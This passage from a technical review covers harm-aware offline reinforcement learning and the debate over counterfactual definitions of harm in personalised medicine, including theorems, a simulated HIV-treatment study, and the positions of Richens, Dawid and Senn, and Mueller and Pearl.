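The three terms come from errors in the estimated harm rates (ε), the limited number of logged steps (n) and the limited number of training rounds (K). The value function has d features, λ₀ measures how well the log covers them, and M is the largest possible outcome. The bound holds with higher probability when κ is larger, and C is an unspecified constant.

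The second bound limits the difference in total discounted harm between the learned policy and π\* to

(2 / (1 − γ)) · (c + 1) · ((1 − γ)R)^(m/(m+1))

Here c and m describe how often the best action is only slightly better than the next one. As the log grows, the harm approaches that of π\*. But π\* may cause a lot of harm if β is small, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that harm stays below a chosen level or below that of the baseline. Li and colleagues also describe a version that measures harm against a baseline policy instead of a fixed action, which is closer to the aim of SPI.

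The theorems assume a Markov decision process with no hidden confounding, a value function that is linear in known features, and a log that covers those features well. They also need accurate estimates of the harm rate, and these estimates depend on the choice of ρ. The definition of harm compares only immediate outcomes from the same state, so if an early action leaves a patient sicker for years, the later bad outcomes do not count as harm from that action.

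The researchers tested the method on simulated records of 8,916 HIV patients over 60 months, with three values each of ρ and β. The policy that ignored harm had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.27. The harm-aware policies had outcomes from 4.90 to 5.70 and harm rates from 0.07 to 0.13. The logged treatments did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.38.

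The harm figures come from the same kind of model that the method uses to penalize harm, so they don't test the method independently. The reported harm rate of the policy that ignores harm is identical for every ρ, although the formula would normally give different rates. The evaluation also reweights each month's action separately, so its results describe the mix of health states that the logged treatments produced, and a new policy could produce a different mix.

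### Should policy rest on counterfactual harm?

Richens and colleagues argue that avoiding harm requires counterfactual reasoning. One could instead give a lower reward to deaths after treatment 2. But they prove that, under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on observable outcomes, there is some change in the environment after which maximizing that objective leads to needless counterfactual harm, even if the algorithm is retrained. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is. It also measures failure by counterfactual harm, so it won't persuade someone who rejects that definition of harm.

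Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, do reject it, and call decisions based on it "dangerously misguided". They are responding to Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl. Pearl developed much of the causal framework that Richens and colleagues use. In one of Dawid and Senn's examples, 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients recover. The treatment could harm anywhere from none to 21% of patients. Dawid and Senn consider this range irrelevant because treating everyone produces more recoveries than any other rule based on the same information.

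The disagreement matters only if causing a bad outcome is worse than failing to prevent one. If the two count equally, h cancels out and only the success rates matter. With extra weight λ on harm, B is better than A only if 0.10 > λh. When h = 0, this is true for any λ, but when h = 0.30, it fails for any λ above one third. The choice of drug would then depend on h, which no trial can measure. If "success" meant survival, choosing A would result in ten more deaths per 100 patients.

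The choice of default matters as well. If B were already the standard treatment, switching to A would harm the 10% to 40% of patients who survive only with B.

Sarvet and Stensrud question whether "first, do no harm" has the counterfactual meaning. In modern medical ethics, they argue, a doctor who follows a proper standard of care has not violated the principle. Two treatments can be equally good on average, and both can be accepted standards, even though each fails some patients the other would have helped. Their alternative definition of harm uses expected utility, which a trial can measure. Under this definition, a doctor harms a patient by choosing a treatment with a lower expected utility than no treatment, given what is known about patients of that kind.

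*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), a reply to Mueller and Pearl, argues that the two approaches agree more often than the dispute suggests. Mueller and Pearl had given an example in which only a counterfactual analysis seemed to detect a harmful treatment. The rejoinder points out that, in their example, only the counterfactual analysis used the data on ordinary practice. It proves that, under their minimal assumptions, both approaches always reach the same conclusion about harm when they use the same information. For the clinicians who succeed in 78% of patients, for instance, the counterfactual bound shows that at least 8% of patients succeed only with A, and the averages show that B is worse for the 40% to whom clinicians would give A.

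Researchers also disagree about whether the unseen outcome exists at all. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) traces the dispute between Dawid and Pearl to Pearl's view that any probabilistic causal model can be made deterministic by adding unobserved variables. Dawid denies this, and the paper's first main result supports him, even by Pearl's own standards. If a patient's response to a drug is partly random, there may be no fact about whether someone who failed on B would have succeeded on A. The share of patients who would succeed only with A, given above as between 0% and 30%, would then have no true value.
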